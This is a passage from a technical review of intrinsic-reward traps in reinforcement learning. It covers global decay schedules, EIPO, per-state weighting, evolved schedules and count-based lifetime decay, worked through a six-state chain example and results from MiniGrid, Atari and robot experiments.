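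The max entropy bonus appears too small to have trapped the agent. Its weight on this map was 0.00001, so the bonus was at most about 0.00002 per step. If reaching the goal is worth 0.5 from where the agent stands, lingering increases the agent's return only when the bonus exceeds 0.005 per step, which is 250 times that maximum. Slow or unstable learning is a likelier cause. ICM had a weight of 0.05, so a trap is possible there. Training may also have been too short to tell. The paper gives its length as 20.48, 10 and 2 million frames in different places, and its settings (1,000 rounds of 2,048 frames) come to about 2 million.

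### The "couch potato" of 2018

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) described "couch-potato" behaviour, in which an agent finds an action with unpredictable results and rewards itself by repeating it. They trained agents with the ICM bonus in three-dimensional mazes where one of the standard actions was to fire a weapon. The agents learned to keep firing until they ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the picture in ways that were hard to predict.

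With no task reward, the ICM agents averaged 72 over 30 runs on a measure of the area they covered. Agents with no bonus averaged 191, and the paper's own method, which rewards only places that take several steps to reach, averaged 475. Removing the firing action raised the ICM agents' score only to 87. In the videos, they tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures, perhaps because small movements there change the view the most.

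The harm was less clear when agents had a task reward. In the mazes with the most distant goals, agents earned an average of 11.2 with ICM, 8.6 without a bonus, and 24.7 with the paper's own method. The firing made ICM much worse than the paper's method, but not worse than having no bonus. These results concern only one curiosity bonus, from 2017, and the attraction came from unpredictability, whereas everything in the six-state chain is predictable.

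### Recognising a trap in training logs

Agents train on the total reward, so total return can rise while the agent gets no better at the task. The logs should therefore record extrinsic and intrinsic return separately. The typical sign of a trap is a high or rising intrinsic return with a flat extrinsic return, though this pattern doesn't prove there is one. In one of Metoyer's experiments, the agents had an extra action that relieved all their needs at once. They acted almost at random and solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs, yet collected 93–96% of the largest possible intrinsic return. It is therefore worth measuring how much a random policy earns before interpreting a high intrinsic return.

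Records of where the agent goes can also reveal a trap, because its visits concentrate on a few states that earn the bonus, often near the start. Counts of repeated events can help, but they need a comparison as well. Metoyer first classed agents as exploiting repeats if they averaged more than five per episode, but agents that had simply never learned the task also exceeded this threshold. Even agents with no bonus picked up the key a median of 5.7 times in their long episodes.

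The most direct test is to set β to zero and keep training the same agent. If the extrinsic return then recovers, the bonus was suppressing it. If it does not, the agent may still have been in a trap without ever having found the goal. Training a new agent without the bonus from the start helps to separate these cases, as it did for Khabibullaev and Dandekar.

Sometimes the test shows instead that the intrinsic reward is helping. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a language-model agent's performance on a simulated chemistry task levelled off lower without its intrinsic reward. Halving or doubling the reward's weight mainly affected how the agent learned and had little effect on its final performance.

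Two other problems can produce a flat extrinsic return:

| | Intrinsic-reward trap | Failure to explore | Attraction to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic return | high or rising | low, or no bonus at all | high while the noise lasts |
| Places visited | a few familiar states with a bonus | few, with or without a bonus | wherever the random source is |
| After setting β to zero | recovers if the agent can find the goal | no recovery | recovers if the agent can find the goal |
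| After removing the randomness | no change | no change | the agent moves on |

On DoorKey 16×16, the largest map Villalobos-Arias and colleagues used, agents without a bonus stayed almost entirely in the bottom left and never learned the task. They had no intrinsic reward to collect, so this was not a trap, though a heatmap alone could suggest one. Only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it. Malegaonkar and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they gave agents a small penalty for stepping off a hidden path. The agents stopped leaving the squares they had found to be safe, and their success rate fell to zero. In a trap the bonus keeps the agent in place, but here adding an exploration bonus got most of the agents with a memory moving again.

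Attraction to noise is harder to distinguish from this failure, because the agent does earn a high bonus. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in a maze containing a noisy television whose channel the agent could change. According to Metoyer, the television slowed learning drastically, though agents sometimes still learned to reach the task reward. Viteri and colleagues show that a count bonus can fail in the same way, because a random display can keep producing images with low counts. If a fixed image replaced the random ones, the agent should stop seeking out the display, whereas an agent in the six-state chain would go on looping.

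## Global decay: lowering the weight of every intrinsic reward over training

The simplest way to prevent a trap is to lower β gradually, though setting it to zero partway through training is a way to test for one. Under global decay, β starts large enough to guide the agent and falls on a fixed schedule until the task reward dominates. The method doesn't require a record of where the agent has been, and it works with any intrinsic reward, including one that never fades by itself. The schedule is hard to choose because the designer has not yet solved the task.

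### Exponential, linear and sigmoid schedules

Malomgré and Simoens propose an exponential schedule:

β_t = β₀ × e^(−λt)

Here β₀ is the initial weight, t is the number of training steps so far, and λ is the decay rate. Each step multiplies the weight by e^(−λ), which is very close to 1 − λ when λ is small. A rate of 0.000005, for example, gives a factor of 0.999995 per step and halves the weight about every 139,000 steps. The weight falls fastest at the beginning and never quite reaches zero. (The paper also uses λ for the per-step factor, so its "lower decay rate" means a λ closer to 1.)

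A linear schedule lowers the weight by the same amount each time until it reaches a minimum:

β_i = β_max − (β_max − β_min) × i/I

The number i counts rounds of training, and from round I onwards the weight stays at β_min. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, use a schedule of this kind as a baseline for their own method. (Their printed formula rises with i, which must be a mistake, because the text describes a decay.)

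A sigmoid schedule keeps the weight high for a while and then lowers it quickly. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, use this version:

β_t = A + (K − A)/(1 + e^(−16B(1 − t/F)))²⁰

K is roughly the initial weight, A is the final weight, F is the planned length of training in steps, and B controls the timing and steepness of the drop. With B = 0.5 and A = K/100, the weight is 70% of K halfway through training and 9% after three quarters. A larger B makes the drop later and steeper, while a smaller B spreads it out but also lowers the starting weight, to about 70% of K at B = 0.25.

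### How long the agent in the chain keeps looping

In the six-state chain at γ = 0.99, leaving becomes better than looping once β falls below about 0.099. Starting from β = 1, an exponential schedule reaches that threshold after 2.31/λ steps, which is about 463,000 steps at a factor of 0.999995 per step and 2.3 million at 0.999999. The decay still to come hardly affects the agent's current choice, because even the faster schedule lowers the weight by only 0.1% over the next 200 steps, and γ discounts most of the reward after that.

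The threshold is roughly proportional to 1 − γ, so raising γ to 0.999 lowers it to about 0.01. The agent then keeps looping for 4.61/λ steps, twice as long as before. The initial weight matters less, since doubling it adds only 0.69/λ steps, the time the weight takes to halve.

The shape of the schedule also makes a large difference. Suppose that three schedules all lower the weight from 1 to 0.01 over the same training run, with B = 0.5 for the sigmoid:

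| Schedule | Weight halfway through | Share of training before leaving is best (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.10 | 50% |
| Sigmoid | 0.70 | 74% |
| Linear | 0.51 | 91% |

The linear schedule leaves the agent less than a tenth of its training to practise the behaviour the designer wants. At γ = 0.999, none of the three schedules would make leaving the trap the best choice, because the final weight of 0.01 is just above the threshold of 0.00999. A minimum weight that looks negligible can therefore keep the trap in place permanently.

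### The costs of a fixed timetable

A fixed schedule lowers the weight according to how many steps the agent has taken, regardless of what it has learned. If the weight starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 0.999995 per step, looping remains the better choice until step 463,000 for an agent that happens to enter S6 in its first episode. If an agent learns more slowly than the designer expected, the bonus fades too soon, before it has led the agent to the task's reward.

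Global decay lowers the bonus for unvisited states as well as familiar ones. With the same decay factor, an agent that first enters a state after a million steps receives 0.7% of the bonus it would have received at the start of training. The states an agent reaches late are often those furthest from the starting point, where it needs guidance most. For example, an expert-similarity bonus might guide an agent through the first half of a long route but be too weak to guide it through the second.

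The threshold of 0.099 applies only to an agent that has learned the value of S6. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, a looping agent takes about 16,000 steps on average to find S6, so it would probably find it long before the weight crossed the threshold. But if the gap had two more empty states, the average would be about 6.4 million steps. By then the bonus would be too small to guide the search, because a neural network's errors would mask it.

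### Decay rates on simulated robots

Malomgré and Simoens compared decay factors on three simulated robots, using recordings of imperfect experts. On Walker2d and Ant, the experts were slightly below the level of an average agent trained without a bonus. On HalfCheetah, the expert was much worse. Training lasted a million steps, with five runs per setting, and the average task returns at the end were:

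| Factor per step | Weight left at the end | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999995 | 0.7% | – | 10,829 | 4,652 |
| 0.999996 | 1.8% | – | 9,378 | 4,804 |
| 0.999997 | 5.0% | 4,188 | – | 4,936 |
| 0.999998 | 13.5% | 4,439 | – | 4,878 |
| 0.999999 | 36.8% | 5,047 | – | 4,951 |
| No bonus | – | 4,201 | 11,223 | 3,604 |

They conclude that the decay rate matters a great deal, but that a designer can estimate it from the quality of the expert, using slow decay for a good expert and fast decay for a poor one.

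The figures support this only loosely. On Ant, all five factors gave returns within 300 of each other and more than 1,000 above those of agents without a bonus, so the rate hardly mattered. On Walker2d, the slowest decay did best, but returns at the two faster rates had standard deviations of about 1,700, and one or two failed runs could explain the gap. On HalfCheetah, the faster of two factors did better, but agents without a bonus did better still. The comparison also includes no agents with a constant β, so it cannot show that decaying β was better than keeping it fixed. And because these robots earn task reward on nearly every step, the results are weak evidence of how decay would affect agents in a trap like the one in the chain.

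### Fixed, sigmoid and adaptive weights in MiniGrid

Andres and colleagues did include a constant weight. They used five MiniGrid tasks that give a reward only at the goal: three sequences of rooms, a corridor where the agent has to find a key, and a maze with keys hidden in boxes. They tested three bonuses: visit counts, RND, and RIDE. RIDE rewards actions that change the agent's learned representation of the scene, and gives smaller rewards for states the agent has already visited in the episode.

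Besides the constant and sigmoid weights, they tested one that adapts to the agent's recent experience:

β_i = β_s × min(G_i/H, 1)

β_s is the constant weight, G_i is the intrinsic return in the latest batch of experience, and H is the average intrinsic return of all batches so far. When the agent earns less bonus than it used to, the weight falls. A variant averages only the last 1,000 batches. The table gives the millions of training steps that agents needed to reach the best possible average return, over three runs:

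| Bonus and weight | 7 small rooms | 10 small rooms | 7 large rooms | Key corridor | Maze with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, constant | 0.93 | 1.87 | >30 | >30 | >50 |
| Counts, sigmoid | 0.96 | 2.27 | >30 | 22.91 | >50 |
| Counts, adaptive | 1.03 | 1.81 | 24.23 | >30 | >50 |
| Counts, adaptive (last 1,000) | 1.03 | 1.81 | 23.63 | >30 | >50 |
| RND, constant | 3.83 | 7.84 | >30 | 10.83 | >50 |
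| RND, sigmoid | 4.04 | 6.02 | >30 | 9.24 | >50 |
| RND, adaptive | 2.02 | 3.21 | >30 | 6.02 | >50 |
| RND, adaptive (last 1,000) | 3.62 | 3.59 | >30 | 7.47 | >50 |
| RIDE, constant | 2.49 | 2.27 | 4.00 | 6.63 | 30.88 |
| RIDE, sigmoid | 5.20 | 5.01 | 3.73 | 6.42 | 29.27 |
| RIDE, adaptive | 2.89 | 1.60 | >30 | 5.93 | 27.65 |
| RIDE, adaptive (last 1,000) | 2.54 | 1.60 | 3.88 | 4.70 | 28.00 |

Andres and colleagues write that sigmoid decay brought significant gains in almost all tasks. In the table, it was faster than a constant weight in six cases and slower in five, and neither succeeded in the other four. Sigmoid decay did better on the time needed to reach 95% of the best return, where it was faster in nine of eleven cases.

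However, most of these differences can't have much to do with decay. If the schedule ran over the full training budget of 20 to 50 million steps, then in nine of the eleven cases the weight was still above 90% of its initial value when the agents solved the task. With RIDE on seven small rooms, for example, the sigmoid agents took twice as long as the others, although their weight was never more than about 5% lower. Chance differences between three runs are a more likely explanation. The clearest sign of a benefit comes from the count bonus in the key corridor, where agents reached the best return only with the sigmoid schedule, after the weight had dropped to about 7% of its initial value.

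The adaptive weight did better, roughly halving the time RND needed on the three tasks it could solve. It failed with RIDE on seven large rooms, and Andres and colleagues suspect that very high bonuses early in training had raised the average H and so pushed the weight too low. Averaging H over only the last 1,000 batches fixed this. They call adaptive decay the most promising option, but note that the number of batches must be chosen carefully. Some runs can succeed even when the entry is one such as ">30", since agents with a constant count bonus solved seven large rooms in two of three runs.

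This adaptive weight would not help in the six-state chain. It falls only when the agent's bonuses fall, and a looping agent keeps earning the maximum, so G_i/H stays at about 1. The method only speeds up the decay of bonuses that already fade, so it has no effect on a fixed bonus.

### When decay is too fast or too slow

*Go Beyond Imagination* (Fu, Peng and Lee, 2023) adds global decay to a bonus that already shrinks with experience. The bonus is a lifetime count bonus multiplied by the number of new states that the agent's latest move brings within reach, according to a learned model. In theory the count bonus falls to zero, but Fu and colleagues found that it falls very slowly when every episode has a new map. So they also multiply the bonus's weight by 1 − ρ for every step of training, updating it at the start of each episode.

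They chose ρ separately for each MiniGrid task, so that the bonus was large at the start of training and close to zero at the end. The values range from 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the smallest key corridor to 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest maze. The weight therefore halves every 460,000 steps in the corridor and every 14 million in the maze, a thirtyfold difference within the same family of tasks.

They also tested how much the choice of ρ matters on a task with 12 rooms. Their preferred value was 0.0000008. At 0.000001, the bonus was sometimes almost gone before the agent had found any goal, and learning suffered. At 0.0000005, half that value, the bonus was still large late in training, which distracted the agent from the task reward and slowed its progress. To choose a value within this narrow range, a designer needs to know roughly how long the agent will take to find the goal, and usually learns this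 only by training agents on the task.

### Decay in training language models

Developers have also begun to use decay schedules when training language models by reinforcement learning. *CDE* (2025) adds a bonus based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a response is under the model. It compares a constant weight with a linear schedule, a cosine schedule (which falls slowly at both ends and faster in between) and a staircase that drops abruptly, and concludes that decay is essential for stable convergence. The comparison measures the trained models' accuracy, so it supports using decay to get a more accurate final model, but it doesn't test whether a constant bonus traps models.

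*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that can consult a textbook while solving problems. The model earns a bonus for using the textbook successfully, and the bonus's weight follows a cosine schedule with a minimum above zero. The weight stays above zero because a model has less incentive to look things up as it gets better at solving problems unaided. In the chain, such a minimum could give the agent a permanent incentive to loop, but here the model earns the bonus only if its final answer is correct, so it cannot collect the bonus instead of completing the task.

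*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) separates exploration from the training of the final model, so the weight on novelty does not need to be precise. Even when that weight was very large, the final model still outperformed its starting point.

### EIPO: letting task results set the weight

Chen and colleagues argue that no schedule fixed in advance can suit every task. They propose Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which adjusts the balance during training according to whether the bonus reduces the agent's task reward. EIPO starts from the constraint that the agent should maximise its total reward only among policies that earn as much extrinsic reward as the best possible policy.

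Nobody knows in advance how much the best policy can earn, so EIPO estimates it by training a second policy. The "mixed" policy pursues both rewards and the "extrinsic" policy pursues the task reward alone. EIPO then works with the quantity

J_total(mixed) + α × [J_ext(mixed) − J_ext(extrinsic)]

where J_total and J_ext are the expected total and extrinsic returns of the policy in brackets. The number α sets the penalty for falling short of the extrinsic policy. For the mixed policy, this amounts to multiplying the task reward by 1 + α and leaving the bonus as it is, so the bonus has an effective weight of 1/(1 + α). Training alternates between two stages:

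1. The mixed policy acts in the environment, and the extrinsic policy learns from the resulting experience how to earn more task reward. In this way, the extrinsic policy benefits from exploration without receiving a bonus for it.
2. When this stops bringing improvement, the roles change. The extrinsic policy acts, and the mixed policy learns to earn more of the combined reward.
3. When that stops bringing improvement too, EIPO updates α and returns to the first stage.

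The update subtracts a small multiple of J_ext(mixed) − J_ext(extrinsic) from α. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the extrinsic one, α rises and the bonus counts for less, and the reverse happens if it earns more. The method assumes that the two policies stay similar, because each learns from experience the other collected.

In the six-state chain, EIPO would correct an agent that knows about S6 but prefers to loop. The extrinsic policy would go to S6, the mixed policy would earn less extrinsic reward, and α would rise. Chen and colleagues start α at 0.5, and it would have to exceed 9.1 before leaving the loop became the best choice. If neither policy had ever entered S6, both would earn no extrinsic reward, the difference would be zero and α would not move, so EIPO cannot help until one of the policies has found the goal.

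### A corridor of moving dots and 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small two-dimensional world. The agent sees only a five-by-five area around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a goal near the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contains red dots whose positions change at random in each episode, so they remain novel and keep producing an RND bonus throughout training. The example is partly a case of attraction to noise, but the agent faces the same choice as in the chain between an easy bonus nearby and a larger task reward elsewhere.

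Over five runs, agents with a constant RND bonus did worse than agents with no bonus, because the dots distracted them. EIPO did best, slightly ahead of the agents with no bonus, some of which may never have found the goal. As intended, α fell for the first 500,000 steps, levelled off while the agents were discovering the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

They then trained agents on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. To compare two methods, they calculated the probability that a random run of one scores higher than a random run of the other on the same game, so 0.5 means that neither has an advantage. The probability was 0.49 for RND with a constant weight against no bonus, so the bonus didn't help on average across all the games. It was 0.65 for EIPO against no bonus (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67).

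Linear decay of the RND bonus did better than a constant weight, but EIPO beat it with a probability of 0.59. The average scores on individual games show how much the effect of decay varies. The decay agents and EIPO also rescale the game's own score, so the table includes agents with a constant bonus and the same rescaling:

| Game | No bonus | Constant RND | Constant RND, rescaled score | Linear decay | EIPO |
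|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 19,251 | 48,303 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Carnival | 5,019 | 5,053 | 4,513 | 4,791 | 5,534 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

In Elevator Action, a constant bonus reduced the agent's score by about three quarters, and linear decay recovered only part of the loss. Lowering the bonus late in training evidently did not undo all the earlier harm. In James Bond, rescaling the game's score was enough to remove the harm, so the original problem was probably the relative size of the bonus and the game reward. EIPO is not always best, since in Gopher it scored less than half as much as linear decay.

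In most games, α rose during training, so EIPO moved from exploration towards the task, much as a decay schedule would. In some games, α fell instead. In Carnival, a late fall in α coincided with a jump in the agent's score, so a schedule that only lowers the bonus would have been wrong for that game.

Chen and colleagues report that EIPO also outperformed RND when they tuned the constant weight on RND's bonus for each game. They tried five weights on six games, from ones that made the bonus negligible to ones that made it far larger than the game's own score, and none worked consistently. They also tested an existing method that keeps the two policies similar but lacks the constraint on task reward. Compared with training without a bonus, it did no better than a constant bonus did, which suggests that the constraint accounts for much of EIPO's advantage.

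The results were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the curiosity bonus ICM and kept the other settings. In the racing game Enduro, the ICM bonus conflicted so strongly with the task that EIPO still performed poorly. They attribute the poor performance to EIPO's inability to switch the bonus off completely. The bonus's effective weight, 1/(1 + α), is above zero at any finite α.

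### A separate weight for each state

EIPO still applies one weight to every state at a given time. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose a weight for each state. Their method, ACWI, gives the agent

total reward = extrinsic reward + c × β(s) × intrinsic reward

where c is a constant of 0.001 and β(s) is the network's output for state s, between 0.1 and 2. After each batch of experience, the network adjusts its outputs so that the weighted bonuses correlate more strongly with the task reward the agent went on to earn. Bonuses that tend to come before success grow, and the rest shrink. A penalty keeps β(s) close to 1 unless there is evidence for changing it.

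Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI with ICM on five MiniGrid tasks, with five runs each, against five constant weights from 0.1 to 2. ACWI matched or beat the constant weights on four tasks and varied less between runs. On two of these tasks they also tracked ACWI's weights, which spread out during training and then settled near the minimum of 0.1. The network had in effect learned a decay schedule from the agent's results. It is unclear whether the constant weights were also multiplied by 0.001. If not, ACWI's bonus was at least 50 times smaller than the bonus under any constant weight, and that difference alone could explain part of its advantage.

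The fifth task was a large empty room where the agent almost never reached the goal early in training. Task returns were nearly always zero, so the bonuses had nothing to correlate with. The weights stayed close to 1, and ACWI had no clear advantage over a constant bonus. EIPO has the same limitation in the chain, because methods that set the weight by task results cannot help an agent that has never found the goal.

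### Schedules found by evolutionary search

Another option is to search for a fixed timetable by trial and error over many complete training runs. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for three bonuses at once. An "agency" bonus rewards any action that changes the agent's position, its direction or what it is carrying. A "novelty" bonus is 1/√N, and a "reactivity" bonus grows as the agent gets closer to the goal. Each bonus has its own weight, which is set at five points spread over training and changes linearly between them, so 15 numbers describe a complete schedule. A constant of 0.003 multiplies all three bonuses.

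Four evolutionary algorithms searched for good schedules. Each started with 12 candidates and ran for 15 generations, keeping and varying the candidates that produced the best agents. To score a candidate, the search trained a new agent with it and measured the agent's task return without any bonus. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba then used the best schedule from each search to train ten more agents. The average returns on two MiniGrid tasks were:

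| Schedule | DoorKey 6×6 | KeyCorridor S3R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved, L-SHADE | 0.744 | 0.266 |
| Evolved, DE | 0.730 | 0.266 |
| Evolved, CMA-ES | 0.714 | 0.902 |
| Evolved, xNES | 0.672 | 0.755 |
| No bonus | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Equal constant weights | 0 | 0 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| Reactivity, then novelty, then agency | 0 | 0.628 |

The best evolved schedule improved on training without a bonus by 11% on DoorKey and 4% on KeyCorridor. Both gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and the paper includes no significance tests. Two of the searches also produced KeyCorridor schedules under which seven of the ten agents never solved the task. The searches scored each candidate on a single training run, always with the same random seed, so they could select schedules that worked for that seed and few others.

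The hand-designed schedules did far worse, scoring zero in five of six cases. Traps may have caused these failures, although the paper does not report what the failed agents did. The agency and reactivity bonuses never fade by themselves, and an agent that turns on the spot next to the goal earns both. If each had a weight of 3 (the search allowed up to 10), the two bonuses would add about 0.017 per step, while delaying the goal by one step would lose only about 0.013.

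All four searches favoured novelty at the start of training. The paper's plots rescale the three weights to sum to 1, so they show how the mix of bonuses changed but not whether the total weight fell. It is therefore unclear whether the searches rediscovered global decay.

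## Lifetime decay: paying less for a state the more often it has been visited

ACWI gives each state its own weight, but it can learn these weights only from task rewards. Lifetime decay also treats states separately, but it needs only a record of visits. The agent therefore still gets the full bonus for a state it first enters after a million steps. Because visits are counted over all of training, a state's bonus never rises again once it has shrunk.

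### How a count lowers the bonus

The program keeps a number N for every state, starting at zero. Each time the agent enters the state, the program adds 1 to N and then pays a bonus of β/√N. With β = 1, the bonuses are:

| Visit (N) | Bonus of 1/√N | Total earned from the state so far | Bonus of 1/N, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
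| 10 | 0.32 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 18.6 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 61.8 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 198.5 | 0.0001 |

An agent that visits a state 40 times in its first episode earns a bonus of only 0.16 for the first visit of its second episode. The bonus falls quickly at first and then very slowly, taking 100 visits to drop to 0.1 and another 9,900 to drop to 0.01. The total an agent can earn by looping through a state has no upper limit, since it grows roughly as 2√N over N visits. But lifetime decay lowers the amount earned per step, which determines whether waiting is worthwhile.

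The same rule works for a bonus that does not measure novelty, such as similarity to an expert. The program divides the original bonus by √N. Malomgré and Simoens propose decay for single states or for whole regions, though their experiments cover only global decay. A simulated robot would need decay by region, because its positions and speeds vary continuously and it almost never returns to exactly the same state.

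### Pseudo-counts and prediction errors in place of counts

When states rarely repeat, the pseudo-counts of Bellemare and colleagues can stand in for N. On Atari games, they used a bonus of

0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01)

The 0.01 prevents division by zero. The bonus is 0.5 for a new screen, 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100, so most of the drop comes with the first sighting.

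"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. When the chicken first reached the top, the pseudo-count for that event was almost zero. The pseudo-count then grew roughly in proportion to the true count, even though the cars were in different positions each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, which reached about 140,000 for the starting position and 1,285 for the top. If a pseudo-count grows at a tenth of the true rate, a bonus based on it takes ten times as many visits to shrink by the same amount.

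The pseudo-count for reaching the top also rose slightly while the chicken waited at the bottom, because the two scenes look partly alike. A state can therefore lose some of its bonus without being visited, which never happens with true counts.

RND's bonus fades as its predictor improves, without any estimate of visit counts. How fast it fades depends on the network and its training, so there is no formula for how many visits a loop would last.

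*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) shows this kind of fading in a related bonus that rewards learning progress, meaning how much the agent's predictions are improving. On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus declined as the agent ran out of new places to explore, then jumped after about 20 million steps when the agent entered an unfamiliar region. Global decay could not produce such a jump, because the bonus's weight would have stayed low wherever the agent went.

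### The chain when only its original bonuses shrink

In the six-state chain, suppose that the program divides each of the original bonuses by √N. S1, S2, S3 and S6 then pay 1 on the first visit and less on every later one, while S4 and S5 still pay nothing. At γ = 0.99, leaving S3 is worth 10.78 if S6 still pays its full bonus, so each step of delay costs 0.108. The agent gains by looping as long as

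1/√N > 0.108

The 86th visit to a state just meets this condition, and the 87th does not. An agent that knows the value of S6 therefore visits each of the three states near the start about 86 times, or about 260 steps in total, and then leaves. The bonus in S6 shrinks too, which makes leaving slightly less valuable and can raise the 86 visits to at most 104. The fastest global schedule in Malomgré and Simoens' experiments would have kept the agent looping for 463,000 steps. Because the counts carry over between episodes, the delay occurs only once in training, and the agent goes almost straight to S6 in later episodes.

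For a general weight β and a value V for leaving, the number of visits is about

N = (β/((1 − γ)V))²

Because of the square, lifetime decay is sensitive to the weight β and the discount factor γ. Doubling β raises the number of visits in the chain from 86 to 289. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 instead raises it from 86 to about 8,300, nearly a hundred times as many. The same change in γ only doubled the looping time under exponential global decay.

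A distant goal makes the delay much longer. In the Doom maze, walking 270 steps to the vest was worth only 0.067 at γ = 0.99. If the agent received a count bonus with β = 1 in the starting area and no bonus on the rest of the route, it would have to visit each nearby state about 2.2 million times before leaving was worth more than staying. With β = 0.05, the weight Bellemare and colleagues used on Atari, it would need about 5,600 visits to each.

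These figures assume that the agent knows the goal. For an agent that has never entered S6, looping is still the best option it knows, because even after 10,000 visits the loop gives a reward of 0.01 per step and the gap gives none. With ε-greedy exploration, the agent still needs about 16,000 steps on average to cross the gap by chance. Lifetime decay does not shorten that search, but by the end of it each looped state gives only about 0.01, so the agent will prefer S6 as soon as it learns that state's value.

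### The chain when every state pays for novelty

Suppose instead that the program pays 1/√N in all six states, whether or not they resemble an expert's. S4 and S5 now pay 1 on the first visit. An agent that expects unvisited states to pay in full compares these bonuses on its first walk:

| Current state | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| S2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| S3 | 0.71 | 1 |
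| S4 | 0.71 | 1 |
| S5 | 0.71 | 1, plus the unknown 10 |

The state to the right is always new, so the agent reaches S6 in five steps without knowing that it contains a reward. The difference is even larger if the agent has already looped for a while. After 86 visits to S2, returning there gives an intrinsic reward of 0.11, while entering S4 for the first time gives 1.

Many agents learn about a bonus only by receiving it, so they cannot anticipate one in S4, but the novelty bonus still helps them a great deal. An ε-greedy agent looping between S2 and S3 steps into S4 by accident about once in 40 steps. If it learns quickly, it returns to S4 for the bonus, and its next accident can take it into S5. It then needs three separate accidents instead of three in a row, so it reaches S6 after about 120 steps instead of 16,000.

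The drawback is that the agent now gets intrinsic reward for lingering in more states. After finding the goal, it makes roughly 90 visits to each of the five earlier states, about 450 steps in total, before going straight to S6 becomes the best choice. This delay is longer than the 260 steps when only S1 to S3 give intrinsic reward, but far shorter than the time saved in finding S6.

Malomgré and Simoens list decay and novelty bonuses such as RND and ICM as separate remedies. The two complement each other, since decay can stop an expert-similarity bonus from keeping the agent near the start, and a novelty bonus can lead the agent through states that the expert recordings don't cover.

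### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical case for count bonuses applies to agents that pay themselves for every action in every state, as in the novelty version of the chain. The algorithm of Strehl and Littman estimates the average reward and the probabilities of the next states from experience, then computes a value for each action a in each state s:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + γ × expected value of the next state + β/√n(s, a)

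n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q, and actions it has never tried start with the highest possible Q. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, that value is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

Strehl and Littman prove that, with a suitable β, the agent will probably behave almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. "Almost optimally" means that the expected return from its current state is within ε of the best possible, where ε is now a margin of error chosen by the designer. The limit on the number of worse steps grows in proportion to

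|S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. The theorem doesn't say when the worse steps occur, and some may come late in training.

The proof depends on optimism, meaning that with high probability the bonus is large enough that the agent never underestimates the value of an action. The plan that looks best to the agent is then either nearly optimal or has a fair chance of leading to an action the agent has rarely tried. Each action counts as rarely tried for only a limited number of attempts, so the agent cannot keep choosing the second kind of plan indefinitely, which makes a permanent trap very unlikely.

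However, the limit is far too high to be useful as a prediction. For a task the size of the six-state chain, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ steps. The best lower bound that Strehl and Littman cite comes to about 12,000 steps on the same basis, which leaves an enormous range. The theorem also requires a large weight:

β = (1/(1 − γ)) × √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2)

δ is the permitted probability of failure, and m is the number of attempts after which the algorithm stops updating its estimates for an action. In this example, β comes to roughly 400 times the largest task reward if the unstated constants are 1 and δ is 0.05. Designers normally use much smaller weights, so the guarantee does not apply to their agents.

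It also covers only tasks with a limited number of states and actions, where the agent observes its exact state. It does not extend to a neural network that learns from images, where the counts and the estimated values are both approximate.

If the bonus fell faster, as 1/N, an agent that knew the goal would leave the loop in the chain after 9 visits to each state instead of 86. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, study a bonus of β/(1 + n) and prove that an agent using it comes close to the best Bayesian policy. A Bayesian agent starts with beliefs about how the environment might work and maximises the reward it expects under those beliefs over a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't explore further if the benefits would probably come too late.

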